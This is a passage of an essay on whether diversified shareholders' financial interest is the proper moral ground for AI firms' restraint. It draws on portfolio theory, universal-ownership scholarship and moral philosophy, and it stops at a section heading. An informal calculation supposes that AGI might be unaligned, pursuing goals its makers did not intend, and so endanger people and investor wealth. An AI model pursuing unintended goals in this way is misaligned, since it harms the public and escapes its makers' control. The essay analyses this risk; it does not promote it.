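# Is Investor Self-Interest the Right Moral Ground for AI Firms' Restraint?

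## The argument that restraint serves investors

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Many researchers, including some at these firms, think such systems carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of very large, hard-to-reverse harm to many people, up to human extinction. A firm exercises restraint when it gives up or delays a profitable AI project, or pays for safeguards, to lower that risk.

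Restraint costs AI firms money, and the firms answer to their shareholders, so one argument for restraint appeals to the shareholders' own interest. Because most large shareholders own stakes in companies across the economy, an AI catastrophe could destroy far more of their wealth than any single AI firm could earn for them. If that is right, an investor who presses an AI firm to slow down is protecting the rest of their portfolio and doesn't need to be altruistic. The ethical question is whether this interest is the right ground for restraint, meaning the fact that makes restraint required, or whether it leaves out the wrong that a firm does to the people whose lives it puts at risk.

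### Shares, diversification and systematic risk

A share is part ownership of a company. Shareholders get part of the profits, through dividends or a rising share price, and usually vote on directors and on proposals at the annual meeting. They can lose what they paid for their shares, but no more. If a company causes damage far greater than its worth, its shareholders lose their investment and the victims bear the rest of the damage.

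Pension funds, insurers and asset managers hold a great many shares on behalf of ordinary savers. These institutions diversify, which means that they spread the money over many companies. The mathematics goes back to papers that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. Suppose that an investor puts equal sums into n shares, that the return on each has a standard deviation s (the usual measure of how far returns swing around their average), and that the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of the whole portfolio, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then:

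s²/n + (1 − 1/n) × r × s²

As n grows, the s²/n term shrinks towards zero, but the term containing r does not. If s is 30% and r is 0.25, a single share has a standard deviation of 30% and a portfolio of a hundred shares has one of about 15.2%. Adding more shares cannot bring it below 15%.

Diversification removes idiosyncratic risk, the risk specific to one company, such as a failed product or a dishonest treasurer. Systematic risk remains, because a recession, a war or a pandemic hits most companies at once. Markets generally pay investors only for bearing risk they cannot diversify away, as Gordon explains in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022).

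The returns of an investor who owns the whole market therefore depend almost entirely on how that market performs. Investors call the market's overall return beta, and a manager's gain over the market alpha. ICCR's *Engaging Asset Managers to Responsibly Steward Fund Assets* (2025), a guide for pension and endowment trustees from a coalition of faith-based and other investors, gives the example of a fund that earns 6% from the market, beats it by one point, pays half a point in fees and ends up with 6.5%. Even among managers who pick their own shares, ICCR attributes 75–94% of the variance in returns to the general level of the markets.

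An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's conduct that falls on others and does not enter its profits. A factory that burns cheap, dirty fuel keeps the savings, while farmers, insurers and others bear the damage. A universal owner is an investor, such as a large pension or index fund, whose holdings are so broad that its returns follow the whole economy. Because this investor owns both the factory and the insurer, part of the cost that the factory imposes on others reduces the investor's own returns.

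### Three claims about investors' interests

People who say that safety is good for investors may mean any of three things, and it matters which.

People who argue that restraint serves investors may mean that it protects the firm's own long-run value. An AI company that releases a dangerous system risks lawsuits, regulation and losing customers, so caution can benefit even an investor who owns only that company's shares. This argument is limited, because shareholders can lose no more than their stake. A disaster that costs the world a thousand times what the firm is worth costs them no more through their shares than one that only bankrupts the firm. A project with a 99% chance of doubling the share price and a 1% chance of catastrophe nearly doubles the expected value of the company, and an investor with no other holdings could reasonably want it to go ahead.

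Under the portfolio argument, the ceiling no longer applies. Diversified investors should want a firm to avoid harms that would cost their other holdings more than the firm gains, even if the firm itself ends up poorer. In that case, the company's interest conflicts with its owners'. Most of what follows concerns this version because it is the only one of the three in which a large loss to the rest of the economy counts financially.

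They may instead mean that restraint serves shareholder welfare, which covers everything shareholders care about, including their moral concerns, and not just the market value of their shares. A shareholder who would rather earn less than profit from endangering strangers has a non-financial reason for restraint. Whether such a reason counts as self-interest is a separate question.

Investors use categories similar to this division. *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing by Makinde and Lee from the Canadian shareholder association SHARE, distinguishes financial materiality (risks to individual assets, such as legal costs and lost reputation), systemic materiality (risks across sectors or regions, such as effects on employment and productivity) and impact materiality (what an investment does to society or the environment, such as discrimination by an automated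 system). Impact materiality is not quite the same as shareholder welfare, because an AI system that unfairly denies people loans has that effect whether or not any shareholder minds.

### From universal owners to systematic stewardship

According to Gordon, the term "universal owner" entered corporate governance in the 1990s, when it referred to pension funds. Robert Monks and Nell Minow observed in 1996 that a pension fund can care about vocational education, pollution and retraining, where an owner confined to one company or industry would see only expenses that put it behind its competitors. James Hawley and Andrew Williams based a political programme on the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism: How Institutional Investors Can Make America More Democratic* (2000), in which universal owners take a growing part in forming public policy.

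Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, gave a testable condition for when restraint serves investors. She sought to explain why large investors were pressing oil companies to cut production, when standard theory assumes that shareholders vote to make each company as valuable as possible. By 2019, 360 institutions controlling $34 trillion had joined one such campaign, Climate Action 100+. Condon argues that these investors were maximising the value of their portfolios instead of each firm. On her account, an owner whose returns track the market should curb an externality when its share of the cost of curbing it is lower than its share of the benefit to the whole portfolio.

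A diversified investor who owns the same fraction f of every company gains from restraint when f × cost < f × benefit, and f cancels out. A fund that owns 5% of every company should therefore want the same policy as a fund that owns 0.1% of every company. A founder who owns 30% of one AI company and little else bears 30% of the cost and collects almost none of the benefit, so the founder should want a quite different policy.

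Condon imagines that BlackRock, the asset manager, forces Exxon and Chevron each to cut emissions by 40%, and that each company's share price falls by 20%. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion. To estimate the benefit, she ran William Nordhaus's DICE, an established model of climate and the economy, once with business as usual and once with 1% of industrial emissions removed each year until 2100. She added up the difference in damages over a hundred years and discounted it at 7% a year, which values a dollar of damage fifty years away at about three cents. Even at that rate, BlackRock's portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of losses, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

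Condon calls this an oversimplification and says a full analysis would have to model how supply and demand respond when investors single out particular firms. If other producers replace the lost oil, the gain shrinks. But she also notes that concentrated shareholders appear to support climate resolutions less than their diversified co-owners do, which is easier to explain if the resolutions benefit the diversified investors' other holdings rather than the company.

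Gordon starts from risk instead of cost. Portfolio theory assumes that investors like returns and dislike risk, so a measure that slightly lowers the expected return can still serve them if it lowers systematic risk enough. Gordon gives the example of an activist shareholder who wants a bank to take bigger risks, against its managers' wishes, when the bank is so large that its failure would hurt the whole economy. He argues that an index fund should consider voting with the managers, even if the risks would raise the expected return on the bank's own shares, because the crisis of 2007–09 showed that one such failure can damage the rest of the portfolio. He thinks large funds should focus on climate change, financial instability and social instability. In his view, trying to improve individual companies' performance is mostly a waste of effort, because diversification cancels out company-specific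 gains.

Gordon calls this "systematic stewardship"; stewardship is the usual word for how investors use their votes and their access to management. He claims that for climate change there is "no trade-off between investor welfare and social welfare". As he describes it, socially responsible investing requires investors to weigh returns against social value, whereas systematic stewardship does not. But he acknowledges that some of what campaigners want from companies has no strong systematic effect, rests on an ethical belief that firms should not impose externalities at all, and so needs "a different justification". Even where a safeguard benefits both investors and society, the public may have reason to want much more of it than investors do.

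### How investor groups make the case now

The argument has since moved from law reviews into trustees' handbooks. Frederick Alexander, who runs The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit that speaks for diversified shareholders, made it in an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). He insists that the approach is not values-based or political investing. In his account, companies are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leads to a result that is bad for all of them. Each firm raises its own profit by shifting costs onto the economy, and diversified shareholders, who own all the firms, bear those costs. Shareholders are well placed to break the pattern because they both profit from it and are harmed by it.

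ICCR describes the same thing as a trade inside the portfolio. A company that saves money by using carbon-intensive energy raises its own profit but reduces the economy's value, which leaves its diversified owners worse off. ICCR proposes guardrails, which are limits on practices that threaten whole systems, and companies remain free to maximise returns within them. In a sample climate policy, the asset manager accepts that missing the Paris climate goals could take 30% or more off the value of a diversified portfolio, and concludes that no single company's gain from exceeding its share of emissions is likely to make up for that loss. ICCR also explains that managers neglect such calculations because clients judge them against the market, and a manager who raises the value of the whole market helps every competitor too.

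Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey by a US shareholder advocacy group, reports that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentions AI in its voting policy. Two smaller funds do, and both focus on firm value. The San Francisco Employees' Retirement System may vote against directors where poor oversight of AI "has resulted in material harm to shareholders", and the Vermont Pension Investment Commission has a similar policy. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, has a broader policy that lists discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations, emissions and job losses. It will consider voting against the responsible director where there is both egregious social impact and inadequate governance. If a poorly governed AI system badly hurt the public but not the company's shareholders, Railpen's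 policy would give grounds for a vote against the director, but San Francisco's would not.

Other investors are moving in Railpen's direction, at least in what they publish. Federated Hermes' *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* predicts more attention to systemic economic risks alongside the performance of individual investments. Makinde and Lee count about 55 AI-related shareholder proposals in the United States and Canada across 2024 and 2025, and sort the main concerns into human rights, misinformation, disclosure and the environment, with no category for catastrophe. So investors have begun to apply the portfolio argument to AI, but its application to catastrophic risk is still largely an extrapolation.

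### The premises and the test

Extended in that way, the argument runs like this:

1. The investors who own most of an AI firm's shares are diversified, so their wealth depends on the economy as a whole far more than on that firm.
2. An AI catastrophe would destroy a large share of the value of their portfolios, and diversification offers no protection against it.
3. A firm that looks only to its own profit leaves most of this loss out of account, and so takes more risk than its diversified owners would choose.
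4. Some act of restraint by the firm would lower the probability of catastrophe by enough to be worth more to those owners than it costs them.
5. A firm should do what serves its owners, taken as the diversified investors they are.

Therefore the firm should carry out that act of restraint.

Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims, and we need evidence to tell whether they hold for AI. Premise 5 is a moral claim that links what investors would gain to what a company ought to do, and economics cannot establish it.

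Premise 4 carries most of the weight, and one can put it as a test. Let V be the value of the portfolio. Restraint pays when:

(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (share of V that the catastrophe would destroy) × V > cost of restraint to the portfolio

Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 60% of a $100 billion pension fund, and a delay at an AI firm would lower the probability of that catastrophe by one percentage point. The delay would be worth 0.01 × 0.6 × $100 billion, or $600 million, to the fund. The fund should ask for the delay if it would lose $400 million in AI profits as a result, but not if it would lose $1 billion.

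The test uses the *fall* in probability, which can be tiny even when the danger is great. If a competitor releases the same system a month later, one firm's delay may have barely lowered the probability. The test also counts cost across the whole portfolio, so when a cautious firm loses customers to a competitor that the fund also owns, the fund recovers some of the lost profit through that competitor.

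### A rough calculation for AI

A supporter of universal ownership has estimated the numbers for AI itself in an informal calculation, offered as quick and unrigorous. The calculation concerns the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most tasks, turns out to be unaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

| Quantity | Assumed or derived value |
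|---|---|
| Chance that somebody develops AGI in the coming decades | 20% |
| Chance that it is unaligned, without an extra push on safety | 50% |
| Chance that investors then lose everything | 50% |
| Expected loss to the portfolio | 5% |
| Share of the portfolio in companies doing AI work | 20% |
| Largest loss worth accepting on those companies | 25% |

The fourth figure is the product of the first three (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05). An investor who could eliminate the danger should therefore give up as much as 5% of the whole portfolio to do it. If the entire loss falls on the fifth of the portfolio in AI companies, it comes to a quarter of the value of those holdings (5 ÷ 20). That is a very large sum to spend on safety, even though the calculation assumes the investor cares only about money.

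The result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that restraint removes the whole risk. If restraint removes only a tenth of it, the acceptable loss on the AI holdings falls from 25% to 2.5%. The catastrophe may also be decades off. Discounted at Condon's 7%, a loss twenty years away counts for about a quarter of its size, which would lower the 25% to roughly 6.5%. The assumed AI share of 20% may be too low as well. Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026) puts seven large AI-exposed companies at roughly 35% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A portfolio with that share in AI would break even at a loss of about 14% on those holdings, which is still 5% of the whole portfolio. But these seven companies have substantial business outside AI, and pension funds also hold bonds and foreign shares, so 20% is a plausible guess.

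Gordon's point about risk has the opposite effect. The calculation treats a 5% chance of losing everything as equivalent to a certain loss of 5%, and most people would not. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption about risk aversion, an investor would pay about 6.7% of the portfolio to avoid a 10% chance of losing half of it. A 5% chance of losing everything has the same expected loss, but the investor would pay even more to avoid it. These adjustments don't change the fact that the inputs are guesses, but they do make the argument hard to dismiss as fanciful, since even a small reduction in this kind of risk can be worth a lot to somebody who owns a bit of everything.

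The method deliberately counts the damage from a catastrophe only where it affects the investor's own portfolio, which leaves out most of the externality. This is a sensible way to persuade investors, because if restraint pays even on this narrow measure, including the remaining harm can only strengthen the case. But the test ignores the number of deaths, so two catastrophes that destroy the same share of V count as equal even if one kills a thousand times as many people.

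Suppose the premises are true and an AI firm's restraint benefits its diversified shareholders on balance. Is that benefit the reason the firm ought to hold back?

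## Prudential reasons and moral reasons

A prudential reason rests on the agent's own interest, while a moral reason rests on what the agent owes to others, or on their good, whether or not it serves the agent. The same act can have both kinds of reason. A driver who repairs their brakes protects both themselves and nearby cyclists, and the cyclists' safety would be a reason to repair the brakes even if the driver were certain to be unhurt in any crash.

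If restraint benefits diversified shareholders, they have a prudential reason to want it. It is hard to say whether the benefit also gives them a moral reason, partly because people who argue about investors and safety often have different questions in mind.

### Ground, motive, incentive and rhetoric

A driver outside a primary school is required to slow down because a child might run into the road and be killed. That danger is the ground of the requirement. His motive for slowing down may be concern for the children or fear of losing his licence for one more speeding offence. The speed camera is an incentive, which gets even drivers who don't care about the children to slow down. If the council puts up a poster about the size of the fine because drivers take more notice of fines than of children, the poster is rhetoric. People who read it don't conclude that the fine is what makes speeding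 past a school wrong.

The same four things can differ at an AI firm. The ground of restraint might be the danger to people's lives, while the directors cancel a model because they fear lawsuits. Pension funds might secure that decision with their votes, and a campaigner might talk to the funds' trustees about portfolio losses because trustees can act on those. The portfolio argument could be useful as an incentive and as rhetoric even if it is false as an account of the ground.

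The reasons people give can hide either self-interested or moral motives. In the newspaper essay *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Friedman (1970) complained that companies used "social responsibility" as a cloak for spending that already served them. He gave the example of a big employer that pays for amenities in a small town, which makes hiring easier and may reduce theft, and then claims to have acted from conscience. A campaigner who fears for human lives but speaks to trustees only about returns presents a moral concern as a financial one.

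### The shopkeeper and the debtor

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price, so a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. He does it because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Kant thought that the shopkeeper does what duty requires but doesn't do it from duty, and that his honesty therefore has no moral worth.

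Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices to keep his customers, and Kant never denied that charging them is right. The example separates the shopkeeper's motive from the rightness of what he does. It also suggests that his motive would be a poor moral ground for fair pricing. If fair pricing were required only because it brings customers back, he could overcharge a tourist who will never return and do nothing wrong.

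The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard generalized this suspicion. When people find their duties burdensome, they ask why they should do them. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, Prichard (1912) wrote that philosophers had answered either that doing our duty makes us happy or that it produces or contains something good. He rejected both answers, but his objection to the first bears on investors. Proof that keeping our engagements is in our interest "only makes us want to keep them", he wrote, and doesn't convince us that we ought to. A person who pays a bill from fear of the county court does what he ought to do, but for the wrong reason, and he owed the money because he had agreed to pay it.

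Hurka (2010), in *Underivative Duty*, shows that Prichard's more usual objection to grounding duty in self-interest was about explanation. Even if doing our duty always served our interests, that would not be why it is our duty. Prichard also sometimes made the familiar point that doing our duty doesn't always serve our interests. In later work he went further and held that whatever explains a duty also fixes its content, so if we have a duty to keep promises because it is to our advantage, our duty is really to seek our own advantage. Hurka thinks the objection about explanation stands without this extra claim.

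If economists showed that restraint pays diversified investors in every realistic case, Prichard could accept their finding. Investors would then have an excellent reason to want restraint, but that would not explain why a firm must not endanger strangers. On his stronger view, the firm's duty would turn out to be a duty to protect portfolios, and avoiding deaths would only be the best way to fulfill it for now.

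Prichard also observed that some duties depend on a past dealing. We owe a debt because we borrowed, and a return for a kindness because somebody did us one. But he thought the duty not to hurt another person's feelings requires only that both of us are human beings in the same world. If that is true of hurt feelings, it is surely true of death, so a firm can have a duty concerning the people its AI system endangers even if they never bought a share or signed a contract.

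All of this relies on intuition, as Hurka acknowledges. A follower of Thomas Hobbes could insist that we have reason to do only what satisfies our own desires, so we have a reason to do our duty only when it serves them. Hurka answers with the example of a man who wants above all to be rich and could best achieve this by killing his cousin for her inheritance. The Hobbesian principle implies that he ought to kill her. Most of us are more certain that he ought not to than we could be of any theory that implies he should. This is not a proof, but the Hobbesian principle also rests on an intuition, which is weaker than the intuition that he ought not to kill her.

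Prichard would have disliked the words "prudential" and "moral", because he believed that there is only one kind of "ought". Hurka agrees and warns that the two labels make a disagreement about what to do look like a disagreement about definitions. The warning is fair, since calling the investors' gain prudential doesn't settle how much weight it deserves.

Self-interest may count for something within morality. Hurka describes a woman who can have 9 units of pleasure herself or give 10 to other people. Many would say that she may keep the 9, but that she must give them up if the others would get 1,000. He suggests that people have a moral permission to favour themselves, which no longer holds when enough is at stake for others. This would explain why an AI firm need not spend everything it has on removing a trivial risk, but it would do much less to justify leaving a catastrophic one in place.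 Besides, the woman is deciding whether to benefit others, and the permission to keep something for oneself is wider than any permission to endanger others for it.

### Acting for the right reasons

Philosophers use "moral worth" for the extent to which an agent deserves moral praise for an act. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues that Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices for profit, would deserve little praise even if the profit motive were reliable. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes that motive reliably produce right actions. The shopkeeper would still do right only by accident, because his motive has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. Similarly, a person who reads *Lolita* for the scandal only happens to be reading a superior novel. On her view, people deserve praise for doing the right thing when they do it for the reasons that make it right, and they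 deserve more praise the deeper their concern.

Someone who makes the portfolio argument in effect claims that such an invisible hand exists for catastrophic risk. If Arpaly is right, that claim could be true without the firm deserving any moral credit.

Markovits (2010) takes a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, arguing that the reasons that move the agent must coincide with the reasons that justify the act. Acting for those reasons differs from simply wanting to do right. Arpaly gives the case of Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would very much like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but holds back because he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing for a morally irrelevant reason, so he deserves no praise. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is theft, but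 helps him anyway. On Arpaly's reading, he does so because he has come to see Jim as a person, and he deserves praise even though he thinks the act is wrong.

An executive could be in Ron's position. Suppose she sincerely believes that endangering millions of people is wrong only because their deaths would damage the portfolios of her company's owners, and she cancels a dangerous model out of a sense of duty. She isn't cynical and doesn't share the shopkeeper's fault, but she has missed nearly everything that makes the cancellation right.

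Another group of philosophers thinks that the agent must care about rightness as such. Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe the dispute as one between two historic camps. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, holds that an act has moral worth when it is motivated by both a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the act is right. The second condition is meant to rule out acts that are right by luck. Suppose an engineer always does whatever will spare people distress. He delays a release because users would suffer, and he is right to, but the same concern would have led him to lie to an inspector to spare his colleagues. He responded to a feature that made the delay right without knowing that it did. Zoë Johnson King argues that people who act in such ignorance do the right thing by accident, and that moral worth requires doing it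 deliberately.

Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, replies that once we take account of conditional reasons, acts done for the reasons that make them right no longer look accidental. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, argues that moral worth doesn't require knowledge. He imagines two people who text moral questions to a wise rabbi. One gets the rabbi's answer, and the other happens to get the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone. Only the first person gains knowledge, yet the two seem to deserve equal praise for acting on what they were told. That looks right, and it suggests that justified true belief is enough for moral worth.

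The dispute makes no difference for a firm that cancels a model purely to protect share values, because such a firm neither responds to what makes the cancellation right nor cares whether it is right. Cunningham, who agrees with Sliwa that moral credit requires knowledge, likewise gives none to somebody who does the right thing to avoid the bad reputation that backing out would bring. The dispute matters for a board that is horrified at the prospect of people dying but never thinks about duty. Arpaly would praise that board, while Sliwa would want to know whether its members knew they were doing right.

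Moral worth concerns motive, so it doesn't by itself determine the ground of restraint. But it depends on that ground, because we can't judge whether a firm acted for the reasons that make restraint right until we know what those reasons are.

### The conditionality argument

One way to find out whether a fact is the ground of a duty is to change the fact and see whether the duty goes away. Applied to investors' interest, this gives a short argument:

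1. If investors' interest is what makes restraint required, then restraint stops being required once that interest changes enough, unless something else requires it.
2. Investors' interest can change while the danger to the public stays the same.
3. When it does, the firm still must not impose that danger.

Therefore something other than investors' interest requires restraint. The danger to the public existed even while restraint was profitable, so this other reason for restraint did too.

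The first premise only states what it means to be a ground. The earlier pension fund example supports the second. The fund should want a delay that costs it $400 million in AI profits, but not one that costs it $1 billion. If analysts raise their forecasts for the model, the cost of the delay can rise from $400 million to $1 billion while the model remains just as dangerous to the same people.

The third premise needs more care, because moral duties also lapse. If the engineers remove the fault that made the model dangerous, the firm may release it. Perhaps a large enough benefit could also justify some of the risk, say if the model were needed to stop a pandemic. So the duty depends on facts as well, and the disagreement is about which ones. The relevant facts are how dangerous the model is and what good it would do, not how much profit the firm expects. Higher expected profits are sometimes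 a sign of greater benefits to customers, but then the benefits are what matters, and they would matter just as much if competition eliminated the profits.

To test the premise, suppose two firms, Aster and Beacon, have each trained the same kind of model, and their own tests show it could help cause a catastrophe. Both cancel it. Aster's board cancels because its diversified shareholders would lose more on their other holdings than they would gain from the model, and the minutes record that it will release the model if the expected gain exceeds those losses. Beacon's board cancels because people could die. On the day they cancel, the public is equally safe from both firms, and both have done what they ought to do.

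A month later, the price of AI shares jumps, release becomes profitable, and Aster goes ahead with it. If investors' interest were the moral ground for restraint, Aster would have done nothing wrong, and Beacon, which still holds back, would be making a mistake at its owners' expense. Anyone who finds this hard to accept agrees with the third premise.

Aster's change of course doesn't by itself prove that its original motive was financial. Arpaly describes a fair-weather friend of benevolence, who acts for moral reasons but cares too little to continue when she has serious troubles of her own. Aster's directors might likewise have cared about the public's safety until protecting it became more expensive. We can tell the two motives apart by imagining a different danger instead of a different share price. If the model threatened to wipe out the value of portfolios but could not injure anybody,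 directors who cared only about their investors would cancel it just as firmly, while directors with a weak concern for the public's lives would lose that reason for cancelling. The minutes leave little doubt about which kind of directors Aster has.

Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether Aster deserved less credit on the first day because of what it would have done later. Isserow, in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, examines whether praiseworthy acts can be accidental and whether it matters how the agent might otherwise have acted. Arpaly treats steadiness only as evidence. A teacher who hasn't missed a class in 26 years probably cares about his students, and that care is what earns him praise. But he might instead have a blind work ethic that he would have applied just as faithfully to running an unsafe fireworks factory with child workers.

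A defender of the portfolio argument can make two replies to the conditionality argument. One is that restraint might have two sufficient grounds, investors' interest and the danger to the public. Similarly, I may owe you a lift to the airport both because I promised it and because you once drove me, and if you release me from the promise, I still owe you the lift. The conditionality argument doesn't rule this out. But it does establish that the danger to the public is sufficient by itself, so nobody needs to prove that restraint benefits investors before concluding that a firm must hold back.

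The other reply is that investors' interest won't change, because owners who hold the whole economy will always lose more from a catastrophe than they could gain from one firm. That is a factual claim about very large losses, and it has little bearing on the small reductions in probability that any single firm can usually offer. If it were true, the two firms would have no occasion to act differently. But Arpaly's invisible hand and Prichard's debtor would still show that an act can be both in someone's interest and their duty without the interest explaining the duty. The lapse at Aster reveals a mistake that was already present when both firms cancelled.

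### If only the outcome matters

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, may find the comparison of Aster and Beacon irrelevant. On this view, preventing a catastrophe saves the same lives whether the board acts from greed or conscience, so its reason doesn't matter as long as the model stays cancelled.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks motives decide whether an act is right. Arpaly quotes John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, as saying that motive makes no difference to the morality of an act, though it makes a great difference to how we judge the person. Prichard, who was not a utilitarian, agreed that rightness has nothing to do with motive.

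For a consequentialist, though, restraint is required because it is better for everybody the risk affects. Shareholders count toward that total alongside everyone else, so the reply does not make investors' interest the ground of restraint. As Hurka points out, the leading consequentialists of Prichard's day, including Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, thought the duty to promote the good was as basic as Prichard thought the duty to keep promises was. They would not have justified that duty by saying that fulfilling it benefits the person who does so.

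The consequentialist also has to care about how long the model stays cancelled. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that prices will move far enough to make release profitable for Aster's investors, the chance that Aster releases within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If Beacon's concern for the public has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing each year, the figure for Beacon is about 10%. These numbers are invented, but a consequentialist has to estimate the real ones, which requires asking why each firm is holding back.

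The concession only makes robustness an empirical matter. Self-interest could prove more reliable than conscience, since boards get replaced and decent people rationalise bad decisions. If shareholder pressure did restrain firms more dependably, the consequentialist should want more of it, and might even advise a conscientious firm to become more mercenary. That advice sounds perverse but is coherent, since it can be right to adopt an unworthy motive when the results are good enough. People who believe that restraint is owed to the public could take the same advice about incentives, as they do with speed cameras, without changing their minds about the moral ground for restraint.

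Markovits thinks utilitarians face a deeper problem, because her account of moral worth has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, and they would struggle to find an equally plausible account of their own. She therefore treats her account as an objection to the utilitarian view of which acts are right. That objection is only as strong as her account, which Sliwa and others reject.

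### Managers who act for investors

This report has so far treated investors' interest as a prudential reason, which it is for investors. But an executive who cancels a model to protect her shareholders' savings may gain nothing and may even lose a bonus. She is acting on her commitment to look after their money, which is a moral reason. The portfolio argument might therefore supply a moral ground through managers' duty to shareholders.

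Friedman gives the classic account of that duty. An executive is the owners' employee and agent, so he must run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the basic rules of society. If he spends the company's money on a social purpose the owners haven't chosen, such as hiring the long-term unemployed over better-qualified applicants, he is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds. Taxing and spending are work for governments, which are controlled by elections and courts, and nobody elected the executive. He may give away his own income or resign for reasons of conscience, but as the owners' agent he may not give away their money.

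If the owners are diversified, they presumably want the best return on everything they hold. Friedman's duty, combined with the portfolio argument, then requires managers to exercise restraint whenever it serves the whole portfolio. This is a moral argument for restraint, because a manager who ignored it would be letting down owners who trusted her.

But people to whom we owe a duty can usually release us from it. Suppose that Aster's shareholders hear about the danger and vote unanimously to release the model. The manager would no longer fail them by releasing it, and her duty as their agent would now require her to. The conditionality argument therefore also counts against grounding restraint in the agent's duty, since that restraint would depend on the owners' instructions, just as restraint grounded in self-interest depends on their returns. Shareholders cannot waive the claims of people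 outside the company, any more than a passenger in a hurry can permit a taxi driver to speed past a school. Whatever obliges the manager to hold back after the vote doesn't come from her duty to the shareholders.

Friedman limited that duty by requiring the executive to conform to the rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". It is unclear how much this rules out. Friedman also objected to an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires and more than the company's interest justifies, which looks uncomfortably close to an AI firm paying for safeguards the law doesn't require. He rejected the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, arguing that people who have failed to persuade a majority shouldn't use company funds to get their way.

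Friedman's own principles point to a better answer in the case of catastrophic risk. He defended markets because, ideally, nobody in them is coerced and everyone who takes part benefits or can stay out. The people whom an AI catastrophe would kill can't stay out. His comparison with a tax also assumes that the forgone profit belonged to the owners to begin with. An executive who trains unemployed people at the owners' expense does spend money to which they have a claim, but one who declines to endanger strangers only forgoes profit that the owners had no right to earn that way themselves.

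In 1991, the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster described what he called the stakeholder paradox. Stakeholders are all the people whom a company's conduct affects, such as workers, customers and neighbours. On a strategic approach, managers attend to stakeholders only so far as they can help or hurt the shareholders, which seemed to Goodpaster to leave out ethics. On what he called a multi-fiduciary approach, managers act as trustees for every group alike. That no longer seemed to him to be business, because it dissolves the special duty to the people who put up the capital. The paradox is that it seems essential for managers to go beyond strategy, yet illegitimate for them to treat everybody as they treat shareholders.

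Under the portfolio argument, managers take the strategic approach on a larger scale. They consider many more harms, including harms to the investors' other companies, but they still judge each harm by its effect on investors.

Goodpaster's solution was to keep managers' special duty to shareholders but deny that it is their only duty. Managers also have the duties that everyone has towards everyone else, such as not to injure or cheat people, and they can meet these without becoming those people's trustees. He invoked the legal maxim that nobody can give what they do not have. Investors can't expect their managers to act in ways that the community could reasonably condemn as unethical, since an owner who has no right to endanger a town can't acquire that right by hiring someone else to do it.

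Critics doubt that the duty to shareholders is morally special in the way Goodpaster supposed. Some base it on public policy instead, arguing that the law makes managers answer to shareholders because companies run this way tend to serve society well. This view has much the same result for restraint, because a duty that exists for the public's good can't plausibly require managers to risk the public's destruction. So the manager's duty to investors can add to the case for restraint, but other people's claims limit that duty. What a firm owes those people, and whether it owes it to each of them, depends on the difference between harming someone and wronging them.

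### Whether a firm can have motives

This report describes Aster and Beacon as if a company could act for reasons, but some people think only human beings can. Friedman wrote that only people can have responsibilities and that a corporation can have at most "artificial" ones.

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that corporations have intentions of their own. When a decision properly follows a company's chain of authority and established policies, it is the company's decision, made for the company's reasons, even if individual directors voted for it for other reasons. On this view, Aster's minutes are good evidence of Aster's motive.

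In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit added an argument from voting. Suppose a board of three will cancel a model only if the model is dangerous and cancelling it would make the public safer. Amal believes both. Bea believes the model is dangerous, but that a competitor would release the same thing anyway. Carl believes cancelling a dangerous model would help, but that this one is harmless.

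| Director | Is it dangerous? | Would cancelling help, if so? | Cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bea | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two questions separately and follow the answers, the firm cancels the model's release, although two of the three would have gone ahead. List and Pettit conclude that a group which keeps its judgements consistent in this way can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that one can't simply infer from those of its members.

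Even if they and French are wrong and companies don't have minds, the case for restraint changes little, because companies put people in the same danger either way. The duty to hold back, and the praise and blame for motives, would then fall to the directors and executives.

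## Harming investors and wronging the public

To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. To wrong someone is to treat them in a way they had a claim against. An assault does both, but either can happen without the other. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from a rival harms him if half his customers leave, but she doesn't wrong him, because he had no claim to those customers. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's letters and never tells anyone wrongs her, even if her life goes no differently as a result.

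Restraint can harm investors without wronging them. If Aster cancels a dangerous model that would have doubled its share price, its shareholders end up poorer than they might have been, but they had no right to earn money by endangering strangers. The portfolio argument is based on how much investors would lose in a catastrophe, but the size of a loss doesn't determine who wronged whom.

### Owing a duty to someone

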